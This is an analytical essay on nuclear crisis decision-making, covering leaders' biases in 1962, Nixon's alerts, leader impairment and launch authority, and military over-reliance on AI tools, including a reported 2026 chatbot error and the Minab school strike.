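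The illusion of validity is the tendency to trust a prediction too much because the evidence for it makes a good story. McDermott describes a study in which Scott Plous found that people thought a nuclear war arising from a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, which is impossible because the second includes the first. On 27 October, Kennedy's advisers received a harsher public message from Khrushchev and then learned that a Soviet missile had shot down the U-2. Together, these events made a coherent but false story that Moscow had decided to fight.

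The last is the prominence effect, a tendency to put one's own security so far above other values that even a small gain in it can seem to justify enormous harm to others. Bombing Cuba was easy to argue for in these terms.

The weakness of all this evidence is that it comes from people other than the leaders it is supposed to explain. The closest McDermott gets is Jeffrey Friedman's 2025 study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, who are not heads of government. Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and they offer their list as hypotheses to check against the records. It is also too easy to find a bias that fits any decision that turned out badly, so a fair test would have to count the decisions that turned out well, including Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for the downing of the U-2.

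### Accident, self-control and the control of others

The economist Thomas Schelling explained differently why sane leaders risk disaster. He compared two nuclear powers to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, and the one who cares less about winning will give in first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In this view, Kennedy's blockade worked because it raised the risk of shooting, and Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to bear that risk.

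Pauly and McDermott object that Schelling left out the people who make the decisions. Even after an accident, somebody must decide to start a nuclear war, and a purely rational leader never would. Brinkmanship works because an adversary cannot be sure that a frightened, angry or humiliated leader will behave rationally. Pauly and McDermott identify three ways it can lead to disaster, and there was an example of each on 27 October.

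Accidents such as Maultsby's flight can happen against everyone's wishes, and leaders then have to choose how to respond. They tend to underrate this danger because they exaggerate their control over events. In experiments, for example, people bet more readily on a die if they roll it themselves. A leader can also lose self-control, by panicking or acting on a false alarm, as Savitsky apparently did, or lose control over others, as Khrushchev did when his generals shot down the U-2.

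Pauly and McDermott think that the most important moments occur in the war room, not on the battlefield. Their view fits the two U-2 incidents better than B-59, whose captain had a nuclear torpedo and could not contact the war room. They would reply, correctly, that one torpedo does not start a nuclear war unless somebody retaliates. But Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the nuclear destruction of an American ship when most of his military advisers already favoured attacking.

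Pretending to be mad does not seem to help a leader. In 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think that he "might do anything to stop the war", and he sent 18 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. Two of them accidentally flew dangerously close to each other. According to Pauly and McDermott, the North Vietnamese saw that he was manipulating them and did not give in. Even if they had believed he was mad, it might not have helped him much, because an adversary who believes this has no reason to expect peace in return for a concession.

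### Did caution end the crisis?

Those who believe that nuclear weapons make leaders careful can point to how the crisis ended. Kennedy chose the blockade over the strike and did not retaliate for Anderson's death. Khrushchev kept his ships from challenging the blockade, and on 27 October he again forbade his commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviets kept this part of the deal secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for a public American promise not to invade.

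Most of Kennedy's advisers had argued against the trade over Turkey. Their concern that it might look like abandoning an ally was serious, but reactive devaluation would also predict their opposition. Kennedy told them that most people would think the trade fair. A bias towards hawkish choices was at most one influence on him, and he overcame it.

The tactical weapons were not part of the bargain, since the Americans did not know about them. Moscow at first meant to leave them in Cuba, and the Cubans wanted to keep them as a defence against invasion. On 22 November Mikoyan told the Cuban leaders that the weapons had to be removed, which was another cautious step and one that Washington had not asked for.

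Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, agree that both leaders changed course, but they place the turning point when each began to fear that he could not control escalation. Before that, each had trusted his arsenal to deter the other. Their account could support either side, because a rational leader should retreat when the risk rises, but so might a frightened one. Pauly and McDermott point out that fear makes people avoid risks, while anger makes them take more. On their view the outcome depended on which emotion prevailed, and another pair of leaders might have been angrier.

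The events that neither leader controlled are harder for the rationalist to explain. Caution clearly helped after the shootdown over Cuba, because the next decision was Kennedy's and he had time to make it. It helped less with Maultsby, who was already over Soviet territory when Washington found out. It could not have helped aboard B-59. Savitsky surfaced the same evening that Robert Kennedy was offering the trade, without knowing about the offer. The president had worried about a clash with a Soviet submarine, but he did not know that this one had a nuclear weapon. Khrushchev's ban on nuclear use in Cuba did not cover the submarines, and he had no reliable way to reach them.

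So the rationalist is probably right about why the two leaders settled, but by then both had given nuclear weapons to people they could not supervise. The National Security Archive (2012) calls the Soviet decision to send the nuclear torpedoes "reckless", but the Soviets made it calmly, weeks before anyone was frightened. The American alert procedures that armed the fighters in Alaska were even older. McNamara, who had helped to manage the crisis, later challenged the idea of crisis management, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024).

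Pauly and McDermott want countries to require more than one person's agreement before using nuclear weapons, and to adopt procedures that make leaders check their own reasoning. In *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023) they write that launch officers "must follow checklists, but political leaders do not". McDermott suggests asking leaders in advance to consider why they might be wrong. These ideas are sensible and would require few resources, but involving more people does not by itself remove bias, since groups in experiments have shown much the same biases as individuals. Kennedy's advisers improved on their first answer because they had several days to argue about it.

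Messmer and colleagues warn against treating the 1962 crisis as a guide to later ones. It was one of the first nuclear confrontations, it depended heavily on two personalities, and both countries have since built much larger arsenals. Historians study it often, partly because both sides have released many of their records. Even so, the Americans took thirty years to learn about the tactical warheads, and about forty to learn how near B-59 may have come to firing.

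## Impaired leaders and the power to launch alone

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and no step in the procedure tests whether he is sober or sane. In October 1962 Kennedy was well enough to listen to his advisers and had several days to do so, but another president might have neither advantage. Richard Nixon, president from 1969 to 1974, is the usual example of the danger. He wanted his enemies to think him unstable, he sometimes drank heavily, and he left office in disgrace. Records from the time document some of the stories about him, others rest on participants' later recollections, and a few are rumours.

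### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon secretly put American forces, including nuclear forces, on alert from 13 to 30 October 1969. The State Department's official documents include a chapter on the alert. Bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines took part, and the navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading to the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong. At the end of the month, Strategic Air Command flew nuclear-armed aircraft over eastern Alaska, according to the National Security Archive.

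The National Security Archive (2023) attributes the alert to the madman theory. A threat to use nuclear weapons over Vietnam was hard to believe, because a rational president would see that the harm far outweighed the gain. If the Soviets doubted that Nixon was rational, they might take the threat seriously and press North Vietnam to make concessions. A White House memorandum of March 1969 proposed making the Soviets worry that the Americans "may get out of control". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official in 1972 that adversaries were supposed to suspect that the White House was "crazy" enough to escalate much further.

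The alert is documented, but its purpose is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reported that State Department historians had full access to the classified record and found "no definitive explanation". They thought Nixon might instead have been trying to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, since the two countries were in a border dispute and there were intelligence reports that Moscow was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. But the dates strongly suggest a link to Vietnam. Nixon had secretly warned Hanoi that he would take drastic measures if there was no settlement by 1 November, and Kissinger asked the military for actions showing that the United States was preparing for "any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969".

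None of this suggests that Nixon was irrational. He had been considering a November attack on North Vietnam, using mines and bombs, and a September report on possible operations included two options for using small nuclear weapons, one against mountain passes into Laos and the other against railways to China. He dropped the attack in October, with large antiwar demonstrations approaching, and ordered the alert instead.

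The recklessness was more in how he ran the operation. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that he could not measure its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". Commanders who do not know the purpose of a signal cannot judge whether it justifies risks such as the near-collision of two armed bombers.

### What seeming mad achieved

No one has found evidence that Nixon gained anything from the alert. The CIA reported on 27 October that the Soviets showed no acute concern, and Moscow did not change its policy on Vietnam. Nixon's earlier signals that year had also failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, a March memorandum suggested bombing Cambodia to show that the United States meant to escalate, and Nixon began the bombing that month, but the peace talks stayed deadlocked.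 In the spring, the navy rehearsed mine-laying in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade.

Nixon had taken the idea from the Korean War. Dwight Eisenhower, under whom he had been vice president, believed that nuclear threats had ended it. In 1965 Eisenhower told President Lyndon Johnson that he had sent China a nuclear warning in 1953 through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. A State Department official searched the files and found no message that specific. Eisenhower's secretary of state had met Nehru but, according to his own notes, had told him only that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion". The National Security Archive thinks that China had other, more important reasons to settle.

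The 1969 alert was a poor test of the madman theory. The Soviets may not have noticed it, or may have assumed it was a bluff, so their inaction is weak evidence of how they would have treated a president they really thought mad. Governments also rarely admit to giving way out of fear, so some successes could be missing from the record. Even so, there is little to justify taking nuclear risks on the theory. For a madman's threat to work, the adversary has to notice it, believe it and still be confident that a concession will bring peace. Nixon seems to have failed on the first or second condition, and Pauly and McDermott's objection to the theory concerns the third.

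### Drink and the alert of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, starting a war in which the Soviet Union supplied the Arab states and the United States supplied Israel. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, ran the American response from the start. According to the National Security Archive, he contacted Nixon, who was in Florida, on the first morning only after making a series of calls to foreign diplomats.

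On the evening of 11 October, the British prime minister wanted to telephone Nixon about the war. Kissinger thought Nixon was too drunk to take the call, according to transcripts described in CBS News' *Nixon Drunk In '73 Crisis*. "When I talked to the president, he was loaded," he told his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, in a passage printed in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kissinger tapes reveal Nixon drunk during crisis*. They decided to say that Nixon was unavailable until morning. The transcript dates from the time, but it records only Kissinger's opinion, and nobody examined the president.

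Over the next three days Nixon was decisive. Kissinger wanted to supply Israel discreetly, with few American military aircraft, while Nixon insisted on a large airlift because the Arab states would blame the United States as much for three planes as for 300. The Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of an official history, credits him with "a far greater grasp of the problem" than Kissinger. His impairment, if Kissinger was right, began and ended within days. A medical examination on 10 or 14 October might have found him fit for office.

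The nuclear alert came two weeks after the missed telephone call. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own if the Americans would not act with it. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises a historian's account in which Nixon was "reported to be indisposed" when the letter arrived, so Kissinger called senior officials together without him. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, raised American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, early on 25 October. In his memoirs Nixon claimed he had already asked for action, "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014), which promotes his legacy, quotes this passage and says he raised the alert himself.

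The alert is documented, but the claim that Nixon approved it beforehand comes from his own recollection, and he had an obvious interest in saying so. The claim that he was drunk that night is closer to rumour. People often conflate it with the transcript of 11 October, but "indisposed" could equally mean that he was asleep or exhausted.

Whatever the reason for Nixon's absence, the episode shows that the president does not make every nuclear decision. Only he could have ordered a launch, but appointed officials raised the readiness of the nuclear forces while he was apparently elsewhere. On 26 October his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, also played down Nixon's public remarks from that evening, telling the Soviet ambassador by telephone that they had been "very much overdrawn", according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. This probably calmed the Soviets, but a subordinate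 with worse judgement could have used the same freedom to inflame them.

Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, and the vice president then takes over. This formal remedy was unavailable from 10 October 1973, when Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned, until Congress confirmed his successor in December.

### Schlesinger's instruction

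Nixon resigned over Watergate on 9 August 1974. On 25 August the New York Times reported that Defense Secretary Schlesinger and General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had kept "unusually close control over lines of command" in Nixon's last days as president. A senior Pentagon official in that story, quoted by TIME, said Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly. The new president, Gerald Ford, was stunned to learn that the reports came from Schlesinger himself, who had talked to journalists over lunch. Ford called his conduct "inexcusable", according to the Defense Department's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*.

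Schlesinger said years later that he had told the military not to act on any White House order "that came in other than through me" and to send it to him. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story, arguing that Schlesinger was its only source and that no document supports it. The essay also describes an ambiguous but unusual message that Brown sent to commanders on 8 August, advising greater vigilance and urging them not to be too eager to carry it out. Officers interviewed in the 1980s were offended by the idea that they had needed a warning. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor, called a message that Schlesinger sent on 9 August "ridiculous", because no officer could act outside the chain of command.

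The evidence for the instruction is therefore a plausible recollection. Schlesinger's words covered any order that bypassed him, so the claim that they were specifically about nuclear weapons is an embellishment. There is also no evidence that Nixon planned to use the military to stay in power.

Even if Schlesinger gave the instruction, it is unclear how much protection it would have provided. An officer who received a valid nuclear order from the president would have had to choose between obeying it at once and following a defense secretary who had no legal right to block it. The instruction also depended on one official's private assessment of the president. Schlesinger may have been right about Nixon, but a defense secretary who misjudged a healthy president could have given the same instruction.

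### How often leaders have been ill

Nixon was one of many leaders of nuclear states whose health gave cause for concern. A study by Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd (2025) collected biographical information on 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight had died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. Another 15 left office alive but had confirmed or possible health problems that may have hastened their departure. Conditions in the two groups included dementia, depression, personality disorders and abuse of alcohol or drugs.

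The study does not use the same denominator for all its percentages. It gives 17% for the eight deaths, although 8 out of 51 is 16%, and 38% for the 15 departures, although 15 out of the other 43 leaders is 35%. Both figures would be correct if the study left out three or four leaders, perhaps those who, like Kennedy, died in office from something other than disease. But the combined figure of 45% is 23 out of all 51 leaders, and with 47 leaders it would be 49%. Either way, nearly half the leaders had a serious health problem that ended, or may have helped to end, their time in office.

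The effect of these illnesses on nuclear safety is much harder to judge. The researchers diagnosed dead leaders from biographies, which describe famous illnesses in detail and may miss hidden ones. They had no control group, such as leaders of non-nuclear states or ordinary people of the same age, many of whom would also have several chronic conditions. Including only dead leaders also skewed the sample towards older and sicker ones. The study did not measure whether illness changed any nuclear decision. Wilson's suggestion that Khrushchev's poor mental health probably contributed to the Cuban missile crisis therefore goes well beyond the data, especially since Khrushchev had strategic reasons for sending the missiles.

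Hidden impairment in a leader is more worrying than obvious incapacity. When the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon fell into a coma after a stroke, he could not order an attack, and everyone could see that he needed replacing. President François Mitterrand of France kept his advanced prostate cancer secret and stayed in office until 1995, although his doctor had concluded in late 1994 that he could no longer carry out his duties. An aide or an adversary would have had no official reason to question his orders.

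Smith, Graña, Bitterlich and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear psychopathy?*, studied personality rather than illness. They asked 149 experts to rate 13 leaders involved in the 1956 Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis or the 1973 Arab-Israeli war on 33 psychopathic traits, each scored from 1 to 4. The leaders with higher scores averaged roughly 2 to 3 on traits related to dominance, self-regard and behaviour, and came from quite different political systems.

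The scale does not diagnose anyone, and Smith and colleagues call their estimates preliminary. They report that the average ratings were reliable, but experts who have read the same biographies may agree because they share the same impression. The 149 experts gave only 155 ratings, so nearly all of them rated a single leader, and part of the difference between two leaders' ratings may come from differences between the raters. Smith and colleagues leave the question of whether such traits affect conduct in a crisis to later research.

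### From the order to the launch

The danger from an impaired leader depends on what other people can do about his orders. An American president can begin the launch procedure at any time, even without warning of an attack. A military aide stays near him with a briefcase that holds the strike options and the means to communicate. The president may consult his advisers before he chooses an option and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. Missile, submarine or bomber crews check the resulting message against their own codes, and at least two people must act together to launch.

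The president can order a nuclear launch alone, although the military requires junior officers to act in pairs. Several checks confirm that the order came from the president, but no one reviews whether he should have given it.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Its reasoning was understandable, since deterrence would suffer if every launch officer first decided for himself whether the president was sane, but Hering never got a satisfactory answer.

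Officers must obey lawful orders and may refuse clearly unlawful ones, such as an order to destroy a city for no military purpose. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, confirmed this to a Senate committee in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know. The right to refuse is also narrow. A president's drunkenness does not make an order illegal, and military lawyers have reviewed the prepared options in advance, so an order to carry one out will usually look lawful. Launch crews see only a valid message and cannot know what led to it. In practice, a refusal would have to come from the few senior officers who had spoken to the president, and he could replace them.

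The president's "sole" authority means that nobody can veto his decision to use nuclear weapons, but he may let others act in his place. Eisenhower's instructions allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. According to the State Department, Ford followed a procedure dating from Eisenhower when, on his first day in office, he put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency.

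According to Podvig, the Soviet General Secretary, unlike the US president, did not have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In Russia today, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are all thought to have terminals for nuclear decisions, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs either of the others to order a launch. France, much like the United States, leaves the decision to its president. India and Pakistan assign it to councils headed by their prime ministers. A council is only a check if its members can refuse, and a dictator's colleagues may agree with him out of fear.

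### Donald Trump and diagnosis from a distance

The question of a president's fitness returned in 2026, when the New York Times asked Donald Trump whether anything could limit his power in the world. He replied, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me." In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott do not diagnose him, but they call the statement blunt but typical of nuclear decision-making, because the world has always relied on leaders to keep calm. His answer was a nearly accurate description of the American procedure for launching nuclear weapons.

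Some health professionals have speculated in the media about Trump's mental health. Their best argument is that the public has an unusually strong interest in the health of someone who can start a nuclear war alone, and that official reports about it can be untrue. In 1955, Eisenhower's doctor described the president's heart attack as a digestive upset, and Kennedy's aides lied about his Addison's disease, a chronic hormone disorder. A president's public words and actions also provide plenty to observe.

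Trump's physician, however, reported in April 2025 that he was fully fit for office and had a perfect score on a short cognitive test. That test screens for dementia and does not measure judgement, but the physician had at least examined him. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on public figures without examining them and obtaining their consent. It adopted this rule after a magazine published psychiatrists' opinions of Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964, who sued and won. People who see a leader only on television cannot tell what his medical history is, how he behaves in private or whether a strange threat is a symptom or a negotiating tactic. The madman theory gives leaders a reason to keep others unsure whether such threats are tactical.

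Political loyalty makes it even harder to judge leaders from a distance. *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton* describes a survey in which voters rated both candidates on 17 items from a standard psychopathy checklist, which is normally completed by a professional with comprehensive information about the person. Voters' ratings of Trump were very consistent across items, with a reliability of 0.95 out of 1, but a settled dislike or admiration of him would produce the same result.

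Nobody has established from a distance that Trump is unfit, and his doctor's report is no guarantee of his judgment in a crisis. In *Trump's health*, a reply to an article in the medical journal BMJ about the ethics of such speculation, Wilson (2026) used his title to call for attention to "broader systemic failures". Those failures seem a better focus for the argument, because the case for a check on the president is equally strong whoever holds the office, and a safeguard that people support only when they distrust the current president is unlikely to last.

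### Requiring a second person's consent

Wilson proposes requiring several people to authorise a nuclear launch. In the United States the second person might be the vice president, the defense secretary or a leader of Congress. How much this would help depends on why the president orders a strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a crisis there is a 1 in 100 chance that a president will order a strike because he is drunk or enraged, and that a sober official would refuse 9 such orders in 10. The risk of a launch falls to 1 in 1,000. If the same 1 in 100 chance comes instead from a false warning that both of them believe, the official might refuse only 1 order in 10, and the risk would still be 9 in 1,000. A second person therefore protects better against one leader's impairment than against misinformation.

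Anger may be nearly as hard to correct as misinformation, since two angry officials may encourage each other. When Post, Slovic and McDermott asked a military sample how they would feel after a serious escalation against the United States, 89% expected high levels of anger and 29% expected high levels of fear.

The most common objection to requiring a second official's consent is that it could delay a launch. If missiles really are on their way, the president has only minutes, and the second official may be asleep or on an aircraft. This is a serious objection to requiring consent for every launch, but it is weak when the president wants to strike first and nothing is approaching, so many reformers would require consent only for first use. Launching on warning, before any reported missile has landed, is harder to handle. Exempting it would leave the president with sole authority when false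 information is most likely, while covering it would require the second official and a substitute to be reachable at all times.

Opponents also worry that the reform would weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating the second official, and allies might doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons first to defend them. Letting the president alone order retaliation after a confirmed nuclear explosion would address the first concern but not the second, because the reform is meant to make first use harder. People who think the threat of first use keeps allies safe will see this as a drawback, while supporters of a no-first-use policy, which Wilson also recommends, will see it as a benefit.

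It is unresolved whether the Constitution lets Congress require another official's consent to a nuclear first strike. Opponents argue that because the president is commander in chief, Congress cannot give anyone a veto over his orders to the armed forces. Supporters reply that Congress has the power to declare war and to make rules for the military, and that a nuclear first strike would plainly start a war. Giving the veto to a leader of Congress would make it independent of the president, but it would raise another constitutional problem because a legislator would be taking part in a military command.

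The president can dismiss a defense secretary, so one who refused to approve a launch might be replaced. In October 1973, days before the nuclear alert, Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. A rule on nuclear launches would have to stop the president from replacing officials until one agreed, for instance by requiring the consent of someone the Senate had already confirmed for that role. Even without that restriction, a delay of a few hours might be enough for a drunk president to sober up.

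## An AI-written intelligence report and a Chinese ship, 2026

Requiring a second official's consent does little good if both officials believe the same false information. An AI chatbot apparently supplied such information in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report had stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that an analyst at Special Operations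 Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

### One news report, four sources

The story comes from four unnamed CNN sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites all four for the move to intercept the ship, but only two for the boarding preparations and the aircraft. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and neither did Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence about the ship originated. Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but this does not make it more certain. Two weeks later, Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, still relied on CNN's account, and there seems to have been no official confirmation or denial by then.

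CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The retellings differ on how the chatbot got its evidence. In Schuler's version, it combined public information with secret intercepted signals, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it both. If the chatbot retrieved the secret material itself, the analyst may never have seen all the evidence behind its answer.

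One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and some retellings went further. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* claimed in its headline that the ship carried nuclear arms. Boarding the ship would have been a grave provocation, but war would have followed only if China had responded with force, and the boarding party would probably have found out what the cargo was. If CNN's sources are right, two nuclear powers came close to an armed clash, though a nuclear war would have required several further decisions.

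### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

The failure started with the chatbot's wrong answer. AI models sometimes produce confident but false statements, known as hallucinations, and one of CNN's sources said that other hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The wrong answer was a technical failure, because the chatbot's designers did not intend it, but hallucination is a well-known fault that any user should have expected.

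The analyst apparently did not check the answer against the evidence. It is unclear whether any rule required a check, since different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes as the kind of document that military officials trust. Their trust is normally reasonable, because a finished report implies that somebody has weighed the sources.

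Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what the assessment is based on.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily. That probably describes the analyst but not the commanders, who apparently did not know a machine was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, so training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labeled as AI-written.

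The operation stopped because someone went back to the underlying intelligence. In June 1980, American officers could dismiss false missile counts because they also had data directly from the sensors. The reader of a finished intelligence report cannot make a similar check without asking for the source material. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer look in 2026. If checking the sources was a regular step before a boarding, the military had a safeguard that worked, though very late. The next false report may go unnoticed if the check happened only because one official happened to be suspicious.

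### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people accept AI advice on a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. Each person had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

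People did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

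People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were most likely to follow a well-trained human, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people with a moderate AI background were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They scored each person's background from 0 to 1, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical use. In their statistical model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with no background, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. For familiarity alone, which measured how much people had heard and read about AI, the chance rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. The result is consistent with a complaint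 from several of CNN's sources that young analysts are used to these tools and are more likely to trust them without enough questioning.

The fall in reliance on the AI at high scores is less certain than the rise at lower ones. The model's coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where they give about 19%. Modelled reliance peaks at a score of roughly 0.42, and three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts more reliance with more background. The unadjusted averages, however, start to fall at a lower score.

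Switching also does not necessarily show bias. About half the advice was right, and the respondents had good reason to listen to it because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, which is little better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the errors directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a later experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

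Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they answered in 2025, after chatbots had become common, whereas the public answered in 2022.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice.

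Neither experiment used a chatbot that could produce fluent explanations, and both tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. They did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Better technology may not prevent either kind. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that an analyst may supervise a chatbot less carefully if it is nearly always right.

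### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews misidentified a British aircraft and an American one and shot them down in separate accidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot's automated system is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the accidents began with an error in this system and involved a complicated series of human and machine failures. Established practice in the units also favoured the automated settings, so the crews trusted the machine partly because of a policy that others had chosen.

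The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made a different error on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

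"Rejected" may be too strong, because the crew seem to have misread largely correct data. The system recorded the airliner climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time and the crew expected an attack, so they may have seen what they already feared on the displays without distrusting the system.

Telling crews to rely less on automation might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers in 1988, because that crew misread the data. The false report about the Chinese ship was more like the Patriot case, although the commanders' expectations may have contributed there too. The United States was at war with Iran partly over nuclear weapons, so a report of nuclear components being shipped in the region was easy to believe.

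### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Officials involved in that inquiry gave an anonymous account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

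Outdated data is the best-established cause. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. This is strong evidence of a latent fault, because someone had noticed the changes seven years before the strike.

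The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or nobody may have recognised what they showed.

The role of the Maven Smart System is disputed. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps military staff choose and manage targets. Before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data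 and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

Both sides may be right. If Maven had no function for detecting old data, it worked as designed, and the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check had been feasible, though it does not prove that Maven was to blame.

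Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all helped review targets. Having many reviewers helps little if they all rely on the same database entry. The reviewers also had less time than usual, because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

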